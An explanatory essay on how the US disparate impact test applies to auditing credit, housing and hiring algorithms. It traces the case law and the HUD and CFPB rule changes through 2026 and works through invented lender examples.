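# Using the disparate impact test to audit automated decision systems

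## The three-step test and how the burden of proof moves

United States law forbids two kinds of discrimination in employment, housing and credit. The first, disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice falls harder on a protected group, such as people of one race or sex, without sufficient justification. The person who complains need not prove that anybody meant harm. The second, disparate treatment, is treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, before Congress passed its law on credit discrimination in 1974, witnesses told it of lenders who would give a single woman a mortgage only if a man co-signed (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). If a lender runs every applicant through the same scoring model and turns down far more Black than white applicants, a challenger will usually have to rely on disparate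 impact, because the lender applies one rule to everyone.

Most software that scores borrowers, tenants and job applicants looks neutral. Intent is also an awkward idea to apply to an algorithm, which is why much of the legal analysis of such systems has concerned disparate impact, according to *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024). Courts decide these claims with a three-step test that they built for lawsuits, where two sides argue over a practice already in use. An auditor may have to examine a model before anyone has sued, with no opposing side, and needs a specification to check it against. It is far from obvious that the courts' test can serve as that specification.

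Three federal statutes matter most. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers jobs. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers renting or buying a home and getting a mortgage. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers every aspect of a credit transaction, so a mortgage lender has to obey both the Fair Housing Act and ECOA. Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it has never decided whether ECOA does. Lower courts have long accepted such claims under ECOA, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under that statute, removed the test from them, effective July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that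 it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

### Who must prove what

At the first step, the challenger must show that a practice harms a protected group more than others. This showing is the prima facie case, and the challenger wins unless the defendant answers it. At the second step, the defendant must justify the practice. This justification is usually called business necessity, though the wording differs by statute, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development has had its own versions for housing. If the defendant succeeds, the challenger can still win at the third step by showing a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call this sequence burden-shifting because a party that meets its burden passes the next one to its opponent.

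Much of the test's history depends on the difference between two kinds of burden of proof. A party with the burden of production has to present enough evidence for its point to be considered. A party with the burden of persuasion has to convince the judge or jury, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, defines "demonstrates" as meeting both burdens. Section 703(k), which sets out the test, uses that word for both the challenger and the employer. An employer therefore loses if its evidence leaves the judge undecided about whether a hiring test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", and a challenger loses if its evidence about an alternative leaves the judge undecided.

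At the third step, Section 703(k) requires not only that a better practice exist but also that the employer refuse to adopt it, and an employer cannot refuse an alternative that nobody has found. This is a difficulty with predictive models because many models can reach about equal accuracy on the same problem while deciding differently on individuals and groups, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Black and colleagues infer that a model with a disparate impact almost always has a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning an alternative that is itself a predictive model, but that developers who do not search for one are unlikely to find it.

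### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The doctrine began at Duke Power's power station in Draper, North Carolina, which employed 95 people, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company kept its Black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the four operating departments. When it ended that policy, it required a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work in any other department. The requirements were the same for everyone, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

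The trial court found that Duke Power had openly discriminated by race before Title VII took effect but had since stopped. The appeals court found no discriminatory purpose in the company's adoption of the diploma and test requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted that finding but still ruled against the company, with no justice dissenting. It reasoned that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them, and had required the employer to show that a requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Duke Power could not show this because it had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance. A vice-president could testify only that the company thought they would improve the workforce in general. White employees without diplomas who had joined before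 the diploma rule continued to do the work satisfactorily and win promotions.

*Griggs* supplied the first two steps. The third came from *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a dispute over whether an employer had properly validated a general intelligence test. The Court remarked that even after an employer proves a test is job related, the complaining party may show that another device would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect. As Black and colleagues point out, the remark did not affect the outcome, since the employer had already failed at the second step. They also find it curious that the Court treated the existence of an alternative as evidence of pretext, meaning a stated reason that covers up a discriminatory one. Pretext belongs to the law of disparate treatment, and it is hard to see why it would matter in a doctrine that does not depend on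 intent.

Fourteen years later, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court voted five to four to make the test much harder for challengers. At the employers' salmon canneries in Alaska, Filipino and Alaska Native workers filled most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs off the lines. At one cannery, 52% of the line workers were nonwhite, compared with roughly 15 to 17% of new hires in office and medical jobs. The majority rejected this comparison because the right benchmark for a job is the qualified population in the relevant labour market. It required the workers to tie the disparity to particular hiring practices. It also reduced the employer's burden at the second step to a burden of production. The employer had only to offer evidence of a business reason, and the workers then had to persuade the court that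 the reason failed. Any alternative the workers proposed had to be as effective as the employer's practice, taking cost into account.

Congress responded with the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, which states in its findings that *Wards Cove* had weakened federal civil rights protections. The Act put the burden of persuasion at the second step back on the employer. It still required challengers to identify a particular practice, unless they could show that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis. Congress did not define what counts as an alternative. Instead, it restored the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. Courts had disagreed before that date about what counts as an alternative and who has to prove that none exists. Congress therefore left the alternatives step the vaguest of the three, although model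 multiplicity makes it the most promising step for algorithms.

Part of the federal government now disputes the settlement of 1991. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice from within the Justice Department, told the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that its guidelines on the test are unconstitutional. The Office reasons that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will make decisions by race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, whose fire department could either keep the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best, and risk a disparate impact suit, or discard them because of the candidates' race. The Office argues that because the Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, it also bars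 the government from pressing employers to do so. It would therefore read the test as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. A practice would then only need to be rational, convenient or helpful to a valid business purpose, while the challenger would have to prove causation strictly and produce an equally effective alternative.

The majority in *Wards Cove* shared the worry about quotas, and so did the Court in *Inclusive Communities*. The proposed second step is much harder to defend. The Office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, among other practices, are job related. Duke Power lost *Griggs* over those same two requirements, and Congress stated in 1991 that one of its purposes was to codify the *Griggs* concept of business necessity. The opinion also does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review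 observes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), an advocacy group. A company that uses a scoring model therefore faces less risk from federal agencies than it did, but about the same risk from private plaintiffs and states.

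### What an audit specification must contain

If audit instructions amount to a specification, two auditors working independently with the same model and records should reach the same verdict. For this to happen, the instructions have to settle five things.

1. The object tested. This could be the model's raw score, the score together with the cut-off for approval, or the whole process from advertisement to final offer. Title VII points to the "particular employment practice", which leaves room for argument when a model draws on hundreds of inputs.
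2. The measure, meaning the quantity that the auditor computes and the people over whom the auditor computes it. After *Wards Cove* the comparison in a hiring case generally runs to qualified people, and somebody has to define "qualified".
3. The threshold, or the value at which the verdict changes. The Court in *Wards Cove* spoke of a "significantly disparate impact" and gave no number.
4. The evidence: which records count, from what period, and who has to supply them.
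5. The consequence of failing. Under the 1991 Act, an employer that loses a disparate impact case owes no compensatory or punitive damages, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination, though back pay remains possible. An audit needs its own answer, such as withdrawing the model or replacing it.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, in *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, ran into some of these gaps when they built a method for finding fairer lending models. They note that before a search can start, somebody must decide whether disparity means a difference in approvals or a difference in how accurate the model is for each group, and whether the alternative must match the original model's accuracy or may fall a little short of it. They ask regulators for guidance on both points, which a programmer cannot settle by writing better code.

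The legal test is more exact than most audit checklists about what happens when evidence is missing, because the burden of persuasion determines the outcome. If nobody can establish a disparity, the practice stands. If a disparity is established but the evidence on justification is inconclusive, the practice falls. If the justification holds but the evidence on an alternative is inconclusive, the practice stands. An auditor can copy this rule directly, but at the third step the party with the burden is often an outsider with no access to the model.

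### An invented lender

In a small example, a lender has 6,000 applicants from group A, 90% of whom would repay a loan, and 4,000 from group B, 80% of whom would. The lender uses a model to choose whom to approve. This model is the one under audit, and it serves as the baseline that the auditor compares with alternatives. Someone then finds another model the lender could use instead.

| | Baseline model | Alternative |
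|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 3,600 (60%) | 3,480 (58%) |
| Approved in group B | 1,800 (45%) | 2,000 (50%) |
| Total approved | 5,400 | 5,480 |
| Approved and would repay | 5,000 | 5,060 |
| Approved and would default | 400 | 420 |
| Share of approved who would repay | 92.6% | 92.3% |

The first two rows give selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get the favourable decision. A challenger would begin with the gap of 15 percentage points between the two groups' rates under the baseline model. The lender would answer that its model picks out better risks, since 92.6% of the people it approves would repay, compared with 86% of all applicants. The challenger would then present the alternative, which cuts the gap to 8 points.

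Whether the alternative serves the lender's purpose equally well depends on how that purpose is defined. The alternative yields 60 more repaid loans but also 20 more defaults, and a slightly smaller share of its loans is repaid. Switching to it makes money only if a default costs the lender less than three times what a repaid loan earns. The three-step test in its general form does not specify which of these comparisons an auditor should use, or how large a shortfall would be too large. A real audit would also be harder than this example, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. To fill in the alternative's column from its own records, it would have to do some guesswork about the applicants whom only the alternative would approve.

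## The federal housing and lending rules, 2013 to 2026

Congress wrote the three-step test into Title VII but never into the Fair Housing Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, Texas asked the Supreme Court what standards and burdens of proof should govern housing claims, but the Court declined to take up the question. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act and writes rules under it, has therefore had considerable freedom to set those standards. It issued three final rules on disparate impact between 2013 and 2023, and in 2026 it proposed having no such rule. The three final rules share the same three steps, but a model could fail under one and pass under another.

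HUD used the test long before it wrote a rule. In 1993 it decided a case about a mobile home community that allowed no more than three people per home. The limit applied to everyone, but by HUD's figures it shut out families with children, a protected group in housing law, at more than four times the rate of other families. HUD's *Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Discriminatory Effects Standard* (2013) turned this practice into a regulation, mainly to make results uniform across the country. By then eleven federal appeals courts had accepted disparate impact claims in housing, but their methods differed. Many used three steps, one weighed several factors against each other, some combined the two, and one had separate tests for public and private defendants.

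### Three rules, two versions of the test

The 2013 rule set out the three steps in a form close to Title VII as Congress amended it in 1991. HUD (2020) issued a replacement much more favorable to defendants, but a court blocked it before it took effect. HUD (2023) then restored the 2013 test, effective 1 May 2023.

| | 2013 rule, reinstated in 2023 | 2020 rule, never in effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must plead | No special list of elements | Facts supporting five elements: the practice is arbitrary, artificial and unnecessary; it has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group; it directly causes that effect; the disparity is significant; the plaintiff's injury relates directly to the defendant's conduct |
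| What the plaintiff must prove first | The practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect | The last four of the five elements |
| What justifies the practice | It is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest | It advances a valid interest, which may be profit |
| The defendant's burden | Prove the justification | Produce evidence of it |
| Who proves the alternative | The plaintiff | The plaintiff |
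| How good the alternative must be | It could serve the defendant's interest with a less discriminatory effect | It would serve that interest equally effectively, without materially greater costs or other material burdens |
| Special defence for predictions | None | Yes |

The difference between "necessary" and "advances" matters for predictive models because nearly any credit model that predicts default better than chance advances a lender's interest in avoiding defaults. To prove its model necessary, a lender would have to show with evidence why it needs that particular model, since the 2013 rule does not accept hypothetical or speculative justifications. The 2020 rule also reduced the defendant's burden from proof to production, as *Wards Cove* had done for employers. HUD argued that *Wards Cove* still governed housing because Congress had overturned it only for Title VII.

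There is only weak support for reviving the *Wards Cove* burden of proof, which Congress rejected in 1991. The Supreme Court cited *Wards Cove* on causation in *Inclusive Communities*, but acknowledged that Congress had superseded it. Although Congress did not amend the Fair Housing Act in 1991, *Wards Cove* was itself a Title VII case.

The two versions also set different standards for the alternative. The invented lender in the previous section could switch to a model that yields 60 more repaid loans and 20 more defaults. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, switching would cut the lender's profit by about 0.6%. Under the 2020 rule, the lender would probably win by arguing that the alternative is not equally effective. The word "materially" would allow the alternative to cost somewhat more, but "equally effective" would allow very little loss of effectiveness. Under the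 2013 rule, the challenger could reply that the alternative still serves the lender's interest because it preserves 99.4% of the profit. The 2013 rule does not define how large a shortfall is too large, so two auditors applying it could disagree.

The pleading requirements would have especially hurt plaintiffs challenging algorithms. At the pleading stage, a court decides from the complaint whether a case may go ahead, before the plaintiff has any right to see the defendant's records. In the proposal that led to the 2020 rule, HUD (2019) accepted that plaintiffs will not always know a practice's purpose, and would have let them proceed by plausibly alleging that the practice had no obvious legitimate purpose. But a credit model has an obvious legitimate purpose, so a rejected applicant would have had to allege facts showing that a model they had never seen was arbitrary, artificial and unnecessary.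 When HUD reversed course, it argued that even the leading housing cases the Supreme Court had cited with approval would have failed at this stage.

The 2013 version is a much better specification for auditing a model that a company has not yet launched, because it covers a practice that "predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect. The 2020 rule dropped that wording. HUD defended restoring the wording by pointing out that the Act itself protects people from a discriminatory practice "that is about to occur". The 2013 version also treats perpetuating segregation as a discriminatory effect in its own right. An auditor who compared only approval rates would miss the segregation caused by a rental model that approved Black and white applicants equally often but sent them to different neighbourhoods.

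Neither version sets a threshold for disparity. Commenters on the 2019 proposal asked whether a "significant" disparity meant one unlikely to arise by chance or one large enough to matter in practice. HUD declined to choose, saying the meaning would vary from case to case. The 2020 rule also stated that HUD's fair housing regulations do not require or encourage anyone to collect data on race, sex or other protected characteristics. An auditor without such data has to estimate each applicant's group before calculating any disparity.

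### The defences for models

The 2019 proposal included three defences for use when a plaintiff blamed a disparity on the defendant's model, "such as a risk assessment algorithm". Each was a complete defence, so a lender that established one would win even if the plaintiff could show a less discriminatory alternative. HUD reasoned that in these situations the defendant's use of the model was not the real cause of the disparity. HUD denied creating a special exemption for algorithms. The Center for Responsible Lending (2019), which opposed the proposal, called it a safe harbour for the entire lending and insurance industry.

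To use the inputs defence, a lender had to list the model's material inputs and show that none relied in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for a protected characteristic. It also had to show that the model predicted credit risk or served a similar valid objective. HUD described this as taking the model apart piece by piece to show that no factor could have caused the disparity. The advocacy group Upturn (2019) objected that a model can have large discriminatory effects without using any close proxy.

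A simple calculation supports Upturn's point. Suppose a credit score is the sum of ten independent, normally distributed inputs, and group B's average on each is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. Each input is a weak proxy for group membership. If the groups were the same size, someone guessing an applicant's group from one input would be right about 54% of the time. Suppose also that the lender sets its cut-off to approve 60% of group A. It would then approve 52% of group B if it used one input, but only 35% if it used all ten. Small differences in the same direction add up, and an auditor cannot detect this by inspecting one input at a time, so the audit has to test the whole model's decisions.

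The vendor defence covered models produced, maintained or distributed by a recognised third party that sets industry standards. The lender had to show that it had not chosen the inputs or methods and was using the model as intended. HUD reasoned that a lender may have no access to the factors inside a vendor's model and so be unable to defend them. It also argued that a successful suit against the vendor could remove the model from the industry, while one against a lender would remove it only from that lender's business.

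Those reasons support suing the vendor as well, but they do not justify freeing the lender from liability. Commenters warned that lenders would have a reason to buy models without testing them. A vendor could then blame its customers for misusing the product, or resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets. Some commenters asked HUD to make clear that a developer could be liable even if it never made a loan, since otherwise a rejected applicant might have nobody to sue.

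The expert defence required a neutral third party to have analysed the model and found it empirically derived, statistically sound, accurate and free of close proxies. A plaintiff could respond that the expert was not neutral or that the analysis was incomplete. This analysis resembles an audit, but HUD set no standard for the certification and did not require the expert to know any fair housing law. Commenters also could not tell whether the model had to be validated before the lender started using it. More importantly, the expert did not have to look for less discriminatory alternatives.

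After reviewing 45,758 comments on the whole proposal, HUD dropped all three defences. It conceded that they were probably unnecessarily broad and said it was premature to address algorithms more directly. It replaced them with a defence for any practice meant to predict an outcome, whether or not the practice used an algorithm.

HUD explained this outcome-prediction defence with an argument about loans. If a lender holds members of a protected group to a needlessly strict standard, those who get loans should default less often than other borrowers. If they default at least as often, the lender can claim that its standard was not too strict for them. This test appeals to auditors because it requires only repayment records, not access to the model's inputs.

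HUD's reasoning is flawed because it compares average borrowers rather than borderline ones. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 people from group A, of whom 900 have a 1% chance of default and 100 have a 12% chance, for an average of 2.1%. Group B has 900 applicants with a 5% chance of default and 100 with a 10% chance. The lender's score overstates the risk of those last 100, perhaps because they have short credit histories, so the lender rejects them. Group B's approved borrowers default at 5%, more than twice group A's rate, so by HUD's reasoning the model was not too strict. Yet the lender rejected 100 people in group B who were safer than 100 people it approved in group A. An auditor would have to compare applicants near the cut-off to find the problem.

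Under the regulation, a plaintiff could defeat the defence by proposing a less discriminatory practice that "would result in the same outcome". If "outcome" meant who gets a loan, no alternative could qualify, because one with the same approvals would have the same disparity. HUD presumably meant something closer to the same predictive performance.

### The injunction and the insurers

Fair housing groups and other opponents sued over the 2020 rule in Massachusetts, California and Connecticut. On 25 October 2020, the day before the rule was due to take effect, the federal district court in Massachusetts issued a preliminary injunction against it. According to HUD, the court objected to the outcome-prediction defence, the weaker standard of justification, the stricter requirements for an alternative and the new pleading burden. It found that these changes risked "effectively neutering" disparate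 impact liability and were probably unsupported by *Inclusive Communities* or other decisions. This was an early finding about who was likely to win, but it covered the features of the rule that would have mattered most for models.

According to HUD's *DE Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2023), the blocked 2020 rule still appeared as the current regulation even though it was not in effect, and people were confused about which standard they had to meet. An auditor who relied on the regulation's text during that period would have applied the wrong standard.

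Insurers opposed HUD's 2013 rule, arguing that setting prices and accepting customers based on risk should be exempt from disparate impact claims. In *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Donovan* (2014), a federal court in Illinois required HUD to reconsider the industry's comments. HUD again refused an exemption in 2016. It said that state insurance laws and potential claims varied so much that nobody could define an exempt practice precisely enough to avoid disputes over its limits.

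The insurers have a stronger argument under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law that protects state regulation of insurance. A state's insurance law prevails where applying the Fair Housing Act would invalidate, impair or supersede it. In *Ojo v. Farmers Group* (2010), a federal appeals court accepted that state insurance law could displace the Fair Housing Act, and asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Texas law conflicted with it. Because the answer can differ from state to state, anyone auditing a home insurance model has to begin with the law of the state where the insurer uses it. The 2020 rule would have added a clause preserving state insurance laws and excused any practice reasonably necessary to comply with a legal requirement. HUD acknowledged in 2019 that, in some circumstances, similar provisions in its proposal would work much like the safe harbour it had refused.

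### The repeal of HUD's rule

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to end disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order's main objection to the test is that it pushes businesses towards racial balancing. It told agencies to review their disparate impact rules and consider repealing them. HUD changed its enforcement before its regulations. It gave priority to claims of intentional discrimination and revoked earlier guidance, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells landlords.

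On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete the 2013 test without replacing it. HUD cited the executive order and a wider campaign of deregulation, and it also gave two legal reasons. The first was that courts keep developing the law, so the regulation is out of date. The second was that HUD's interpretation has carried no special weight since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. HUD concluded that the courts should decide what the Fair Housing Act requires.

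The point about *Loper Bright* is fair, since that decision makes the 2013 rule less authoritative. The point about developing case law is weaker, since it would count against almost any regulation and an agency can update an old one. HUD wrongly describes its own rules as presuming unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups. Under the 2013 test, a difference in outcomes alone does not complete even the first step.

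HUD's policy is to allow at least 60 days for comment, but it allowed only 30 for the repeal because, in its view, the repeal "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". If that is right, the repeal cannot do much to end disparate impact liability in housing.

The notice gives the wrong citation for the 2020 final rule, a small error that could mislead anyone tracing this history. It cites 84 FR 42854, which is the first page of the 2019 proposal and its three model defences that HUD later abandoned. (FR is the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of rules.) The final rule begins at 85 FR 60288, the citation that HUD (2020) gave in a correction notice that October.

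In a supplement published on 10 August, HUD (2026) extended the repeal to its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, such as public housing. The existing regulations bar recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. That wording is broad enough to cover a housing authority's tenant-screening software. HUD would delete this ban and the references to effects in its rules on where recipients may build. The Justice Department made similar changes to its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.

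HUD's legal position is stronger on Title VI, because the Supreme Court stated in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination and that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce regulations that go further. The practical effect of the change is hard to judge because HUD does not track how many of its Title VI investigations and reviews rested on disparate impact alone. It had 500 active and 585 closed from 2023 to 2025.

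The comment period on the supplement ended in early October 2026. No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the 2013 test remains in the Code of Federal Regulations.

### The change to Regulation B

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has already removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B, which implements ECOA, effective 21 July 2026. The regulation used to state that Congress intended the "effects test" of *Griggs* and *Albemarle* to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. Under its official commentary, a neutral practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the creditor could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means. This was a short version of the whole test, with its own standard for judging less disparate alternatives.

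The Bureau argues mainly from the text of ECOA, which forbids a creditor to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other listed characteristics. Title VII also forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act also forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court relied on such phrases when it held that those statutes cover effects as well as motives. ECOA has no comparable phrase, and the Bureau does not think the legislative history can make up for its absence.

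The Fair Housing Act's own section on lending poses a problem for this argument. Section 805(a) forbids mortgage lenders and others in the business of real estate transactions to "discriminate", but it does not contain the words "otherwise make unavailable". HUD reads *Inclusive Communities* as finding support for disparate impact claims in that section too, because the Court had interpreted similar language in another civil rights law the same way. ECOA's wording is closer to Section 805(a) than to the phrases the Bureau finds missing. The Bureau can reply that the Court was interpreting a different statute with a different history, so the question remains open, but the text favours the Bureau less clearly than the Bureau suggests.

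A lawsuit filed in May 2026 challenges the change. *Loper Bright* weakens the Bureau's position as much as HUD's, because courts owe no deference to either agency's view of whether a statute imposes disparate impact liability. Even if the Bureau is wrong, lenders gain something from the new rule, because ECOA protects creditors that act in good faith in conformity with the Bureau's rules. A lender that stopped testing its models after July 2026 would surely invoke this protection, but how far it would help is uncertain because the rule does not require anyone to use a model with a disparate impact.

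### What the agencies cannot repeal

An agency can withdraw its reading of a statute, revoke its guidance and stop bringing cases, but it cannot amend the statute or overrule the Supreme Court. The effect of a repeal therefore depends on whether the disparate impact test came from the agency, the statute or the Court.

Under Title VI, the disparate impact test came from regulations, and only the government has been able to enforce it since *Sandoval*. If HUD deletes its provisions, a rejected public housing applicant will have no disparate impact claim under Title VI against the housing authority. The applicant could still sue under the Fair Housing Act, even if HUD had no rule, because that claim rests on the Supreme Court's interpretation of the statute. NFHA reports that the state attorneys general who promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections also included housing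 and lending in their guidance.

ECOA falls between these two situations, because disparate impact claims under it rest on lower-court decisions that the Supreme Court could still reject. A mortgage lender remains subject to the Fair Housing Act whatever happens to Regulation B, but for a company that makes car loans or unsecured personal loans, ECOA is usually the only one of the three main federal statutes that covers its lending.

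If HUD completes the repeal, courts will have to settle the details of housing claims without a regulation (Lehman, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, 2026; Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). Judges could keep the 2013 burdens, which largely followed existing case law. They could also accept HUD's 2020 argument that *Wards Cove* still governs housing, or return to the varied methods they used before 2013. They are much more likely to change the wording of the claim's second and third steps than to reject the claim itself.

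An auditor of a mortgage or tenant-screening model should record which version of the disparate impact test the audit applies. The 2013 version is the sensible default because it is still in force and places a heavier burden on the defendant at every step where it differs from the 2020 version. A model that passes the 2013 test should therefore also pass the 2020 test, but the reverse may well not be true.

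## Identifying the practice and showing that it caused the disparity

Every version of the disparate impact test requires the plaintiff to identify a practice and show that it caused the disparity. At Duke Power this was easy because everyone faced the same diploma requirement. It is harder for a rental applicant rejected after a computerised background check. The practice could be the software company's collection of records, the program it wrote, the landlord's choice of settings, or the leasing agent's decision to reject the application after reading the result.

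Courts have sound reasons for making plaintiffs choose a specific practice to challenge. A judge who does not know exactly which practice is at issue cannot tell whether it or one of many innocent causes produced the disparity, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas explained in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs* (2016). The usual remedy is also to remove the practice, so the plaintiff has to identify one that a court can remove.

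### The Dallas tax credits

That ruling ended the leading case on causation, which concerned apartment buildings. The federal government gives states tax credits to distribute to developers of low-income housing, and a Texas agency ranked the developers' applications largely by a points system. The Inclusive Communities Project (ICP), a Dallas non-profit, helped low-income, mostly Black families find homes in white suburbs. The families paid part of their rent with housing vouchers, a public subsidy. ICP cared where the new buildings went because the owner of a building with tax credits may not turn people away merely for using a voucher.

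In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the plaintiff argued that the state housing agency had kept Dallas segregated by approving tax credits for too many projects in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Between 1999 and 2008, the agency approved credits for 49.7% of the non-elderly units that developers proposed in areas less than 10% white, but 37.4% of those proposed in areas at least 90% white. In the city of Dallas, 92% of tax-credit units were in census tracts where white residents were a minority.

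The trial court ruled for ICP on these figures. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that disparate impact claims are allowed in housing, but it set limits on them and sent the case back. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that a statistical disparity is not enough without a policy that caused it. He said a "robust causality requirement" would protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. Without it, he feared, companies and public bodies would adopt racial quotas to keep their numbers balanced. He added that a single decision about where to build might not be a policy, and that the claim should fail if federal law had left the agency little choice.

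The same trial judge then dismissed the claim. ICP mainly challenged the agency's discretion to depart from the points ranking, and the judge held that discretion in general is not a specific policy. ICP also wanted the agency to keep its discretion and use it to desegregate housing, which the judge saw as a complaint about intentional discrimination.

Even if discretion counted as a policy, ICP had not shown what would have happened without it. In 1999 the agency gave credits to a 100-unit project that had scored 92 points, while the top-scoring application, with 95 points, was for 160 units. Both were in mostly minority areas, so the judge concluded that following the points strictly would have widened the disparity. In 2005 following them strictly would not have changed the awards. ICP also did not dispute the agency's statement that no developer had applied to build in the mostly white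 areas of the city of Dallas since 1995, so the agency's choices could not explain the lack of units there.

One project from 1999 is weak evidence about a whole decade, but ICP had the burden of proof and had not worked out the full comparison. The comparison is valuable to auditors because it lets them calculate a practice's effect by removing the practice, leaving everything else the same, and measuring how the disparity changes. This would have been laborious for ten years of a state agency's decisions, but a company that has kept its applicants' data can rerun a scoring model in an afternoon.

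### How strict the causation requirement is

Appeals courts disagree about whether "robust causality" added anything to the law. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, decided in *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co.* (2019) that the Supreme Court had set a stricter standard than HUD's 2013 rule. It upheld the dismissal of the Inclusive Communities Project's complaint against Dallas-area apartment owners who refused housing vouchers, because the complaint did not allege enough facts about causation. The Ninth Circuit has required proof that the challenged policy, and not some other factor, caused the disproportionate effect. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, has given the phrase less weight. In a 2025 case against the lender Emigrant Mortgage, it found no new rule requiring judges to use the words "robust causality" in jury instructions,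 though it agreed that defendants are not liable for disparities they did not cause.

Emigrant asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, and its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2025) presented the dispute as being about legal standards rather than the facts of one case. The Court declined on 12 January 2026, as the law firm Orrick reported in *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026), so the disagreement remains. If HUD deletes its rule, Lehman expects courts to rely more on their own circuits' precedents, which would make the disagreement matter more.

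Williams (2018) argued that the requirement is redundant and that the Supreme Court should discard it. The charge of redundancy is fair, because HUD's rule already required proof of causation and Justice Kennedy read the rule as excluding disparities with other causes. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, objects instead that courts now look for a direct link between a policy and a disparity while ignoring the history of segregation behind both.

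On the better reading of the causation requirement, a practice must cause the difference in decisions but need not cause the underlying difference in people's circumstances. Otherwise, a lender could argue that its model did not cause the disparity in its approvals because it did not give Black applicants shorter credit histories. If that argument worked, hardly any predictive model could have a disparate impact. Duke Power had not caused North Carolina's racial gap in high school graduation, yet it lost *Griggs*, a case on which Justice Kennedy relied heavily. The Fourth Circuit accepted a similar causal link in *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), where a Virginia mobile home park required every adult resident to prove legal immigration status, even though the park was not responsible for its Latino residents being more likely to lack papers.

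### Loan officers and formulas

Lending cases show why it matters whether a person or a formula makes the decision. Kumar and colleagues recount that in the 1950s and 1960s individual loan officers judged who was creditworthy. Discretion over pricing lasted longer. Some mortgage lenders calculated a base rate from the borrower's credit risk and let loan officers or brokers add to it as they saw fit. Black and Hispanic borrowers sued, arguing that they paid larger mark-ups than white borrowers with similar credit and that the practice causing this disparity was the lender's policy of allowing mark-ups.

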